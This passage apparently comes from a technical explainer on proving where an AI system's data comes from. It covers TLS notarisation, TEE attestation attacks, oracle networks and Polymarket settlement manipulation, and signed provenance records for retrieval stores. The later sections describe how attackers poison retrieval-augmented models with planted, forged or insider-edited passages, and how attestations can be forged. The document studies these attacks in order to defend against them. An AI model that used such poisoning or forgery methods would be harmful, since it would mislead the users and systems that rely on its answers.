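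The client could still cheat by opening the recorded bytes with a different key to get a different reading. A zero-knowledge proof after the session prevents this. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the client first proves that it knows the master secret, the value from which TLS derives the session keys. The same secret determines a check value that client and server exchange at the end of the handshake. If the check value matches the one in the recorded traffic, the secret belongs to this session. The client then proves the value needed to compute the server's tags, and the witness recomputes the tag on every record it saw from the server.

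Proxy mode adds the assumption that the witness is connected to the real server. TLSNotary warns that someone who can redirect the connection to an impostor can fool the witness, for instance by corrupting the domain name lookup or the routing announcements that steer internet traffic. The server's certificate does not prevent this if the client helps the attacker. An accomplice on the route could pass the handshake through to the real weather service, so that the certificate and signature are genuine, and then replace the reply with one encrypted under keys that the client supplied. The witness would record 40.1 °C with valid tags. The attack requires the client's keys, so an outsider could not carry it out without the client's help, but a policyholder who runs the client and can also tamper with the route could.

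The request reaches the server from the witness's address, which is also a practical problem because many websites block data-centre addresses. TLSNotary notes that the common workaround, sending the traffic through a household connection, adds another intermediary on the part of the network that has to be safe.

### A TEE that makes the request

The third kind of witness is a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor. The program opens the HTTPS connection, checks the certificate, receives the reply and signs it with a key it generated inside the TEE. In a properly designed system, the processor's attestation covers both the program and the matching public key, so a checker can verify the attestation and then the signature on the reply.

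*πCreds* (2026) traces this design to the Town Crier system and the later cryptographic designs to DECO. The industry calls all of them zkTLS, a name that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as a misnomer for the TEE versions because they contain no zero-knowledge proofs.

The TLS connection ends inside the sealed area, so the machine's owner, who controls its network cable, can delay or drop the reply but cannot change it. But the program handles everything in readable form, including any password or access key in the request, so a broken seal exposes those as well.

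| | MPC-TLS | Proxy mode | TEE proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who connects to the server | The client | The witness | The program in the TEE |
| Who must be trusted, besides the server | Client and witness not to collude | Client and witness not to collude; the network between witness and server | The chip maker, the author of the program, whoever has physical access to the machine |
| What the witness can read | Only what the client reveals | Which server it is, and what the client reveals | Everything |
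| What an attacker on the network path can do | Block the session | With the client's help, replace the reply | Block or delay the session |

An attacker can defeat all three by getting a certificate authority to issue a false certificate for the weather service's domain and also controlling the network route. None of the three checks whether the temperature the server reports is correct.

For public data such as the deduction or the airport temperature, the TEE's access to the content does no harm, and speed often determines the choice of method. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) reports that Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks from zkTLS to a TEE for speed. TLSNotary argues against this tradeoff and acknowledges that it is not neutral.

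The choice also depends on who acts as the client. If an untrusted tool server fetches a page for an AI system, the system's operator can be the witness and needs no third party. Proving origin is harder when an intermediary has to assemble the request itself, for example by adding its own access key to text the agent wants to keep private. *TrustedARI* (2026), which concerns routers between agents and paid services, finds that existing notary designs would either reveal the agent's text to the router or require proofs over too much of the session to be practical.

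### Whom the proof convinces

Suppose the policyholder runs the client and the insurer runs the witness in an MPC-TLS session. The insurer knows it did not help forge anything, so it can treat the result as conclusive, but a third party cannot rule out that the two invented the session together. Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof, and the TLSNotary project states that every zkTLS protocol today has this property.

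The witness can act as a notary and sign an attestation that a genuine session with this server took place, including commitments to the data exchanged. Anyone can check the signature later, but it is reliable evidence only if the notary is honest and its signing key is secure. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the part of the reply the client reveals matches what the notary witnessed, but not that the notary witnessed a session at all.

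A blockchain program that makes a payment based on web data cannot join a TLS session, so it verifies a notary's signature. When people say that such a program "verifies the web proof", it is easy to miss that the program relies on whoever holds the notary's one key.

In an insurance dispute, if the insurer signs the attestation as witness, a court has little reason to suspect collusion, because the insurer would have been forging evidence against itself. This protection comes from the choice of witness rather than the cryptography, since an attestation signed by a relative of the policyholder would be just as valid mathematically.

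Where no such party exists, the client can obtain attestations from, say, five independent notaries, and the checker can require that three agree, so a cheating client has to corrupt three notaries instead of one. Each notary witnesses its own session, though, and the temperature may move from 39.9 to 40.1 °C between sessions, so the contract has to specify in advance which reading counts. Some projects also make notaries deposit money that they forfeit if they cheat. This deters only cheating that someone can prove, and a forged session may leave nothing to compare it with.

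A stronger option is to split one notary's job among several organisations so that none of them can sign alone. Grigor and colleagues, discussed below, list this option, but TLSNotary describes an MPC notary of this kind as not yet practical. It is more common to run the notary inside a TEE. *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK* (Xie, 2025) calls this the best practice against collusion, drawing on the experience of Primus Labs, a company that reported 360,000 successful attestations at the time. Running a notary in a TEE is safer than running a proxy in one, because the notary does not see the content of the session. If the TEE fails, the checker must again trust the notary's operator.

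### How TEE attestation fails

In 2025, three attacks weakened the assurance that attestation gives when the attacker has physical access to the machine. A TEE encrypts what it writes to the computer's memory. On current server processors this encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same location always has the same encrypted form. Someone who places a device between the processor and a memory module can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the signing key by watching the memory while the processor's own attestation software was signing. Battering RAM used a device that interferes with memory instead of only watching it.

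Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, stole the attestation key from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign attestations for programs that ran with no protection at all. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors while running the workload outside any TEE. If a temperature were fetched through a TEE proxy, an operator using this attack could produce a valid attestation for a program that returns whatever temperature the operator types in.

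The manufacturers do not dispute the results but say the attacks lie outside what their products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Responding earlier to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not issue a vulnerability number and that anyone relying on a platform should understand how well it is physically protected. One of Intel's newer memory protection modes helps against Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the encryption of existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

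Intel's position is reasonable for a cloud customer who already trusts the data centre, but it offers little to someone using a TEE to avoid trusting the operator. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. They argue for a "Proof of Cloud", cryptographic evidence that the processor sits in an identifiable provider's building. Such evidence varied between providers when an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual published the post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. According to the post, attestations from Google's confidential virtual machines carried no Google signature tying the processor to a Google site, so the same published firmware started elsewhere would have produced a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on this. Microsoft's attestations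 did carry such an endorsement, but were harder to check independently in other ways.

The same post notes that having more operators run the same fetch improves integrity, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but weakens secrecy, because each extra operator could leak a secret. The secrecy problem doesn't arise for public data such as a tax page.

Physical security does not stop every attack, because some need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious cloud host can use Fabricked, an attack presented in a USENIX Security 2026 paper, to forge AMD attestation reports with software alone.

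### Attested TLS and the wrong machine

A valid attestation does not protect a connection unless it comes from the machine at the other end. An agent that sends its access key to a TEE proxy needs evidence that the attested program, and not someone in between, is receiving the key. Attested TLS, a family of designs, binds the attestation to the TLS session for this purpose. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

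Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined designs in which the TEE produces its evidence during the handshake. They modelled seven ways of tying the evidence to the session in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven allowed a relay. Without physical access, an attacker can obtain genuine evidence from a genuine TEE and present it on a connection that ends at a different machine, which the client then accepts. Sardar and colleagues propose a better binding, but conclude that handshake evidence alone may never be tied to the keys that protect the actual data.

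Several vendors accepted the finding. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026, Privasys acknowledged the problem in early July, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory at the end of July. The proponents of one competing standard withdrew their draft. Sardar and colleagues also list Meta's system for private AI processing as vulnerable, though the August version of their timeline includes no reply from Meta.

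Others dispute the extent of the damage. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, published by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, agrees that the flaw exists but attributes it to one protocol construction, not to the hardware or to remote attestation in general. That seems right, but the affected products are just as exposed. *TEE Anchor* (2026) goes further and argues that in well-built designs, where the evidence includes the server's certificate, a relay works only if a private key has leaked, and that under its assumptions a leak requires a physical attack. The software attacks on AMD processors make that assumption hard to rely on for the machines they affect. *TEE Anchor* recommends checking that a trustworthy organisation owns the machine, and says that collecting the evidence after the handshake should also stop relays.

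A designer of a TEE proxy can avoid much of this by having the program sign each reply with a key named in its attestation. The temperature can then be checked whatever route it took, and a relay cannot alter it undetected. The relay can still read the request. That matters little if the proxy handles only public data, but a proxy that handles access keys needs the stronger binding.

### Proving what an agent did: VET

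The methods described so far each cover a single request. An agent makes many requests, and the host it runs on could change any of them. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the adversary, which may replace the model, alter its inputs, invent outputs or selectively hide them. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

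The framework starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's language model and every tool it may call. For each one, the document gives the address of the service, hashes of the functions that build the request and read the response, and the means of proof, such as a particular notary's public key. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so the host cannot change an entry unnoticed. To check an output, a verifier tests the proof against the notary's key, confirms that the request and response fit the listed functions, and accepts the output if it matches what those functions extract.

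A tax assistant's document could name irs.gov as the source of the deduction and specify the function that extracts the figure from the page. A host that changed $16,100 to $16,500 on the way to the model could not produce a valid proof. But the proof would still be valid if the function extracted the married couple's figure by mistake.

Grigor and colleagues prove that the combined scheme is secure only against attackers that all its component proofs can resist. The notary's key in their sample document uses P-256, an elliptic curve, so moving the notary to a post-quantum algorithm would require a new identity document and a new identity.

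The framework's test case is VeriTrade, a trading agent that fetches prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, since that data is public. It reaches its language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, through MPC-TLS with a notary, because those requests contain an access key and may contain private instructions. Each trade comes with a proof that anyone can check.

The host can still suppress or delay results, or run the agent repeatedly and show only the run it likes. The scheme also doesn't prove freshness, so an old proof can pass as a new one. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted time-stamps or random values from a public source. For the airport temperature, a checker could at least require the revealed fields to include the observation time, and refuse any reading it has already paid out on.

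The framework also assumes that every outside service on the list behaves as specified. Grigor and colleagues put faulty services, and services that collude with the host, out of scope. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption in DECO, which treats the server's response as the truth. The assumption seems hard to avoid, since a proof about a conversation with CoinGecko can only contain what CoinGecko sent. If CoinGecko returned a wrong price, VeriTrade would trade on it, and every proof attached to the trade would still verify.

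## Getting one value from many sources through an oracle network

The usual way to guard against a wrong source is to ask several sources and combine their answers, as an oracle network does. Engineers built these networks for blockchain programs, where a wrong input can release money that nobody can get back.

### The oracle problem

A program on a blockchain cannot call a weather service itself, so it depends on whoever supplies the temperature. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, describes this as a contradiction, because people use blockchains to avoid trusting any single party and outside data brings back the need for that trust.

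*What Is a Blockchain Oracle?*, an explainer from the company behind Chainlink, the most widely used oracle network, describes how a single oracle can fail. It can go offline and leave the program with stale data, or deliver false data. Either way, the program acts on the data automatically and nobody can reverse the transaction.

An AI agent can fetch the temperature from a web page itself, but it can't look at the thermometer, and someone may have tampered with the hosts and relays the reading passed through. If the agent can pay a claim or place an order, its mistakes may be nearly as hard to undo as a blockchain transfer. The agent can query several sources itself, or read an oracle network's signed report and check the signatures, which doesn't require a blockchain.

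### One reporting round

Suppose 21 operators report the Phoenix temperature to the insurer's program. Networks differ in the details, but the steps below follow the general scheme of Chainlink's Off-Chain Reporting, in which the operators carry out most steps among themselves and send the blockchain a single report. The scheme tolerates f dishonest or broken operators as long as the total is more than 3f, so with 21 operators f can be at most 6.

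1. Fetch. One operator leads the round and asks the others for a reading. Each operator queries its sources and, if it has several, takes the middle value.
2. Sign. Each operator signs its reading together with the number of the round, so that nobody can reuse it in a later round, and sends it to the leader.
3. Agree. The leader waits for 2f + 1 = 13 signed readings, sorts them and sends the list to everyone. Each operator checks the signatures on the list and then signs the whole report.
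4. Take the median. The middle of 13 readings is the seventh. At most six are dishonest, so at least one honest reading is as low as the median or lower, and at least one is as high or higher.
5. Publish. Once f + 1 = 7 operators have signed the report, one of them sends it to the blockchain.
6. Check. A program that holds the operators' public keys confirms that seven different operators signed this exact report. At least one of the seven must be honest, and that operator has checked the list. The program also compares the report's time with a limit set in the contract, since yesterday's report has valid signatures too.

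In Chainlink's ordinary feeds, a shared program on the blockchain checks the signatures, and the insurer's program only reads the stored value and its timestamp. These feeds "push" a new value on a schedule or when the value has moved by a set percentage, so the stored value may lag behind the real one. In a "pull" feed, the consumer brings in a fresh signed report when it needs one.

The median protects against extreme values much better than the average. If twenty operators report 39.6 °C and one reports 400 °C, the average is 56.8 °C and the median is still 39.6 °C. A dishonest minority can still move the median within the range of the honest readings, which matters when a payout depends on an exact threshold. Suppose nine honest operators read 39.9 °C, six honest operators who looked a minute later read 40.0 °C, and six dishonest ones report 45 °C. The median of the 21 is 40.0 °C and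 the insurer pays, although most honest operators saw a lower number. The contract can reduce this problem by naming the exact observation that every operator must report.

### What the number of operators is worth

Suppose each of the 21 operators is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors have nothing to do with each other. The chance that at least 11 are wrong in the same round is

P = Σ C(21, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(21−k), for k from 11 to 21,

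where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k operators out of 21. The sum is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one in a billion. Even that is a little pessimistic for a temperature, because the median goes wrong only if the errors lie on the same side.

This result depends on the errors being unrelated. The table uses the same 5% error rate but varies the source of the errors. In the last two rows, the operators themselves make no mistakes.

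| How the value reaches the network | Chance that most of the readings used are wrong |
|---|---|
| 21 operators with unrelated errors | about 1 in a billion |
| The same, but the round closes after 13 readings | about 1 in a million |
| Three unrelated sources, each read by seven operators | 0.7% |
| One source, read by all 21 operators | 5% |

When all the operators read one source, the 21st adds no more accuracy than the second. If a common fault misleads every operator in one round out of a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, nearly a million times the risk from independent errors. Operators can share a cloud provider, a software library or a data vendor, and they also share a signature scheme. Chainlink's operators on Ethereum sign with a 256-bit elliptic curve, the size that Valsorda now distrusts, and an attacker who could break it could forge seven signatures as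 easily as one.

Polymarket, a website where people bet on events with cryptocurrency, ran a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. The rules relied on a single map of the front line. According to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map to show a false Russian advance, the bet resolved, and the advance then disappeared from the map. An oracle network would not have caught the error if all its operators had read that map while it showed the false advance.

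Few studies measure how much operators' errors overlap. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) does so for language models. Three models from different companies answered 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for bets on events. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote should have been right 91% of the time if their errors were independent, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. Kota gave all three models the same search results, which probably made their errors more alike, but many real operators also buy their data from the same vendor.

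### Four designs and whom they ask the reader to trust

Chainlink relies on a network of operators who are separate from the producers of the data. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes the layers behind its bitcoin price. Several data firms each compute an average price across exchanges, weighted by trade size. Each operator takes the median of the firms' figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. Users have to trust that most operators are honest, that their sources differ, and that whoever controls the list of operators will not misuse it.

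Pyth and API3 get data directly from its producers instead of through separate operators. Pyth collects prices from exchanges and trading firms, while API3 has companies that run data services sign their own values. An intermediary cannot change an API3 value without invalidating the producer's signature, and a program can still take the median of several producers' values. Readers of Pyth also depend on the network that combines the prices. In both cases the producers may have a stake in the number, as a trading firm does in the price of bitcoin. The design also needs several producers, but the Phoenix airport has only one official weather station.

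UMA's oracle is called optimistic because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, which they lose if the answer turns out wrong. According to Kota, others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it. A disputed answer can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's token, which takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters on the wrong side lose part of their stake. An unchallenged answer is therefore evidence of accuracy only if someone who knew the right answer was watching and would have thought a challenge worth the money.

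Polymarket uses UMA to settle its bets. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, used blockchain records to count 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the trading volume of disputed Polymarket markets at $972 million.

Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell published in 2016, is the single-operator design behind the TEE proxies described earlier. It's quick and has no committee to corrupt. But it relies on one program reading one website, with nothing to check the result against, and an attack on the TEE breaks its only safeguard.

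| Design | Whom the reader trusts | What produces a false value |
|---|---|---|
| Operator network (Chainlink) | Most of the operators, and whoever chooses them | A source that most operators share; collusion |
| Signed by producers (Pyth, API3) | Most of the producers, and with Pyth the network that combines their prices | Producers who gain from a different number |
| Optimistic (UMA) | Someone to watch and object; then a majority of the voting tokens | Nobody objecting; large holders voting for a false answer |
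| One operator in a TEE (Town Crier) | The chip maker, the program's author, and the website | A broken TEE; an error on the website |

### The disputed vote of March 2025

In March 2025, bettors on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from the equivalent of 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25. The bet then paid out as "yes", although the two countries had announced no agreement. A person had to put up only $750 to propose an answer.

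One "yes" voter held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was among the five largest stakers. Many users suspected manipulation, though Malwa reports no proof of it. Polymarket admitted that the bet had settled too early but denied that this was a "market failure" that would justify refunds.

After another dispute that June, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, gave DL News the standard defence of the design, which is that a manipulated oracle would make the token worthless, so its holders have a strong reason to vote honestly. That argument holds for a voter whose money is mostly in tokens, but one who also has a large bet on the outcome can weigh a certain gain this week against some fall in the token's price. The penalty for wrong votes doesn't help much, because the vote decides which answer counts as right.

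Voting power is also concentrated. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine holders controlled half of it in June 2026. Nechepurenko describes a newer version of UMA's oracle that can restrict who proposes answers. That should keep out careless proposals, but it leaves the final vote with the same token holders.

### When a trader can move the price itself

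Dai and colleagues studied a case of oracle manipulation in which traders had changed the price itself, and the reported price could still be accurate.

In February 2026 Polymarket opened a bet that pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start. It settled on Chainlink's price at the closing instant. Someone who held "up" could buy bitcoin in the last few seconds, lift the price above its starting level and collect. Chainlink's design uses medians, so a trader would have to move the price on many exchanges at once. Moving the price on Binance, the largest exchange, can do this because other traders exploit any gap between exchanges, which keeps their prices within a few hundredths of a percent of each other.

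After the launch, net order flow on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The jump was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the bet was close to even, when a small push was most likely to change the outcome. Part of the price movement, about a quarter in the close cases, reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

The researchers next picked out the 1,613 periods, a tenth of the total, with the largest final burst relative to normal trading. When bettors had given one side at least a 90% chance and the burst ran against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. This comparison is not conclusive evidence of manipulation, because a large burst of honest selling would also help the underdog. The reversals, the timing and the change that followed in August are better evidence.

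The study attributes $8.2 million in profits over about two months to 821 wallets out of roughly 243,000, and finds that ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same periods. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the suspect periods and made at least $2,000 in them, so high profits are partly built into the definition. The data also cannot show what any trader intended. The same wallets roughly broke even the rest of the time, which would be odd if their owners were simply good at predicting bitcoin.

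In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the bet on an average price, and from August 14 the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push confined to the final ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. Heavy favourites that faced a burst then lost 2.5% of the time, against 2.0% in ordinary periods. Dai and colleagues also followed 921 wallets that met their definition in the 79 days before the change and had made $7.4 million in suspect periods. Over 79 days under the new rule, those wallets made $8,000 in such periods. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall, although any group chosen for its past profits tends to do worse later. A longer bet also gave traders less reason to push. Late order flow rose 7% with Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled on the same feed.

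None of this required a dishonest operator, so adding operators would not have prevented it. The airport policy has the same weakness if it pays on a single reading, because someone with access to the thermometer could warm it for a few minutes, much as somebody did in Paris. Heating the sensor by 3 °C for five minutes raises a one-hour average by only 0.25 °C. But a policy based on the hourly average might not pay for a genuine peak of 40.1 °C that lasted ten minutes, so the two parties have to decide which event they are insuring.

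### Language models as oracles

Many questions can't be answered from a price feed or sensor, so a person normally has to read the news to answer them. Oracle companies have tried using language models for this. The best-known test is Chainlink's own, described in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, March 21, 2025). Chainlink sells oracle services, so it had an interest in a good result.

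Their system first rewrote the question with explicit dates. It then searched the web through a service such as Perplexity or Gemini and collected the full text of the cited pages. Finally, it reasoned from that text to an answer. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions were 1,660 betting outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 traded in each.

The system's answer matched Polymarket's recorded outcome 89.3% of the time. The match rate was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics. The overall error rate of 10.7% means about 178 wrong settlements in markets of at least $100,000 each.

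Vass and colleagues traced many of the errors to questions involving time, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or whether an interest-rate rise came before or after a GDP report. News articles rarely count things or put related events in order, because few readers want that. Stating the dates explicitly in the question improved the results.

Kota points out that the test did not exclude events the model might have seen in training, and that heavily traded markets also get heavy news coverage. The answer key is also flawed because it consists of Polymarket's own outcomes. Four days after Chainlink published the test, the mineral deal market settled as "yes". A model that correctly answered "no" would have counted as wrong. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and a current model would probably score higher.

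Vass and colleagues doubted that having several models vote would remove shared biases, because models increasingly train on the same data. Kota's results support that doubt, since a majority vote gained half a percentage point over the best single model. In one of Kota's examples, all three models had read estimates that together put a bill's Medicaid cuts above the threshold in the question, but they answered "no" because no source said outright that the bill had become law.

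Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota blames on confident but mistaken models persuading the others. But revisions turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, a net loss of two, which is far too small to explain a drop of almost seven points. Most of the gap must have existed before the models saw each other's arguments, perhaps because the prompts differed.

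Disagreement between the models was more useful than their votes. When the three split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. The cut-off for high confidence came from the same 1,189 questions, so accuracy might be lower on new ones.

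The weighted vote was right on only 70% of weather and climate questions, though there were just 27 of them. A direct reading from a weather service would presumably have settled many of these. Caldarelli argues that AI can help an oracle choose sources and spot anomalies but still depends on outside inputs nobody can verify.

### Which facts suit an oracle network

Oracle networks work best for numbers that several parties measure separately, with an agreed unit and time. The price of bitcoin qualifies if the contract averages it over a long enough period. Exchange rates and interest rates set by trading also qualify. For the results of major sports events, which thousands of people watch, a simple majority of operators works well in place of an average.

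The Phoenix temperature is not a good candidate, even though it is a number with a unit and a time. Commercial weather services often repeat the reading from the airport's own station, so 21 operators who query different services may still be relying on one thermometer. To protect against a faulty or heated sensor, the contract would need readings from other nearby instruments and a rule for handling disagreements.

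The standard deduction has a single source, the IRS, so every honest operator would fetch the same page. Taking a median can even give the wrong amount. If eleven of the 21 operators still had an old copy of the page with $15,750 and ten had the current $16,100, the median would be $15,750. Operators should report the tax year along with the amount and require an exact match, but one TLS transcript proof from irs.gov would give the assistant much the same assurance with a simpler setup.

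These networks handle free text worst, because paragraphs have no median. Operators who fetch the same web page a second apart may get different bytes if the page contains advertisements or a clock, and then they cannot sign the same hash. They can agree on the hash of a fixed file, such as the PDF of a statute, which at least shows that they all saw the same document. Summaries written by language models will differ between operators even when all are accurate.

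Turning the text into a yes-or-no question gives the operators something to vote on, but the result then depends on how the question is worded. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that Polymarket's market creators had added to their rules. In 1,426 of the 1,711 cases where a clarification could be matched to a request for an answer, it came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer, when people could already hold bets.

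The $345 million market that Dina describes depended on the meaning of "permanent." The bet required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Fetching the announcement from more sources would not have told the voters whether an interim agreement was permanent.

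## Keeping the proof attached in the document store

Text that an oracle network cannot combine usually reaches an AI system through a document store, where a passage may sit for months after its origin was last checked. The source's signature rarely survives when the text is cleaned and split into chunks before storage. The store then turns each chunk into an embedding, the list of numbers that the retriever compares with the question, which a signature on the text does not cover. The pipeline therefore has to make its own record of the text's origin while it still has the original, and keep that record with each chunk.

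### From the original page to the receipt

For the passage that gives the $15,000 deduction, the procedure could run like this.

1. Verify the document on arrival, before any program cleans it. The IRS page has no signature, so the best evidence is an HTTPS connection to irs.gov, and the pipeline should record exactly that instead of a plain "verified". It also keeps the untouched page and its hash.

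2. Clean the page, split it and hash each chunk. The hash should cover the text as the model will receive it. The pipeline notes the version of the cleaning program, so that an auditor can run the same version on the saved page and get the same chunk.

3. Sign a record that links the chunk to its document, such as the one below.

4. Commit to the whole index with a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashes of these records. The pipeline signs the root with a date and a serial number, and lodges a copy where its own staff cannot change it.

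5. Recheck at retrieval. For each chunk the retriever returns, hash the text again, compare it with the record and check the Merkle proof against the latest root. This has to happen after the last program that might shorten or rewrite the text. A chunk that fails stays out of the prompt.

6. Issue a receipt with the time, the root, the chunks in order with their hashes, and the hashes of the full prompt and the answer.

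```
{"checked_by":"https","chunk":"irs-2024-10-22::c3","chunk_hash":"sha256:…","cleaner":"v4.2","document_hash":"sha256:…","fetched":"2024-10-23T09:00:00Z","source":"irs.gov"}
```

The pipeline, not the IRS, signed this record, so a reader now has to trust whoever runs the pipeline. The saved original reduces the trust needed, because an auditor can repeat steps 1 and 2 for any page the IRS signed.

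A Merkle tree over a million chunks has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each chunk's proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, or 640 bytes in total, and doubling the number of chunks adds only 32 bytes to it. The whole tree takes about 64 megabytes. Signing only the root avoids a bulky post-quantum signature on every chunk.

The tree also catches rollbacks that signatures on single records miss. If someone with write access restores last year's chunk along with its genuine record, the signature passes, but the chunk has no valid proof against the current root. A deleted chunk shows up only when someone recomputes the root over the whole store, because the check at retrieval covers only the chunks that came back. The drawback of the tree is that every change to the store changes the root, so a new chunk has no proof until the pipeline signs the next batch.

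Designs differ in which text they hash. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz hash the exact bytes of each chunk. Patil strips invisible characters first and blocks a document if stripping removes more than a fifth of it, which also guards against text hidden from human readers. Either choice works if the signing and checking programs follow the same rule.

Much of this procedure has official backing. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends hashes for data in storage and in transit, a signed, append-only database of changes, and quantum-resistant signatures. Most of its detailed steps concern training data, so the operator of a document store has to adapt them. It also recommends that the person who makes a revision sign it. A shared pipeline key can't replace that signature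 because it shows only that the pipeline accepted an edit, not who made it.

### What signed records stopped in a test

The first version of Patil's RAGShield paper, from April 2026, tested signed records on a store of 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 200 questions and 63 attack documents. Fifteen came from outsiders and had no signature, ten had forged signatures and eight contained hidden text. Ten came from an insider with a valid key. The other twenty came from an adaptive attacker who also had a valid key, kept the wording close to existing passages and planted extra documents that seemed to confirm the false one.

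Signature checks alone cut the success rate of outside and forged attacks to 0%. Insider attacks still succeeded 8.0% of the time and adaptive ones 11.0%, the same as with no defence. RAGShield therefore also compares each new document with those already in the store, and Patil reports a 0% success rate for all five kinds of attack when both checks are used.

The comparison covers only new documents. When an insider edited documents already in the store, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 8% to 13% for the other attacks with no defence, presumably because an edit removes the original passage instead of competing with it. Patil proposes storing a hash of each document and checking it later, much like step 5 above, but did not test the idea. It should stop an insider who can write to the database but cannot run the ingestion program. An insider who can run that program will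 get a new, valid record for the edited text.

Patil's experiment used HMAC tags in place of Ed25519 signatures, simulated the rival defences, and did not include a deployed model. The 0% for outsiders follows from the design, since the gate refuses documents without a valid signature. The comparison with existing documents depends on the store being clean at the start. When 5% of the store was already poisoned, attack success rose to 5.7%, and it levelled off at about 13% as the poisoned share approached 20%.

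### Signing most of the store

Few organisations can sign everything, so a formula in the same paper looks attractive. If p is the share of documents with valid signatures, and the attacker cannot forge one, then

attack success with RAGShield ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without it.

According to the proof, an agency that signed 90% of its documents would cut successful attacks to a tenth. An attacker could plant text only among the unsigned documents, and the proof uses their share of the store as a limit on success.

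That last step is wrong if the store still admits unsigned documents, because a retriever picks passages by how well they match the question, not at random, and an attacker writes passages to match it. Kapelinski and Kreutz gave a small open model the five best-matching passages for each of 100 questions, after an attacker had planted five passages per question, and 98 answers matched the attacker's. The 500 planted passages were mixed in with 2,681,468 genuine ones. If every genuine passage had been signed and the store had still admitted the 500 unsigned ones, the formula would put attack success below 0.02%. But signing the genuine passages doesn't change how the retriever ranks them, so the result would still be 98%.

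If the store refuses all new unsigned documents, outsiders can't plant anything, whatever the value of p. The formula still holds, but the share of signed documents doesn't affect the result. Protection against this attack depends on the rule for unsigned documents, so an operator who has signed 99% of a store but left an open upload form has gained very little.

RAGShield's trust weighting could also help, although Patil says the formula does not rely on it. The retriever multiplies each document's similarity score by a trust value, 0.8 for agency publications and 0.1 for unsigned text. A planted passage that matches the question perfectly would then score 0.1, while a signed IRS page with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.4. But the retriever marks down legitimate unsigned pages by the same factor, and on a topic that no signed document covers, the planted passage still ranks first.

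### When only a number changes

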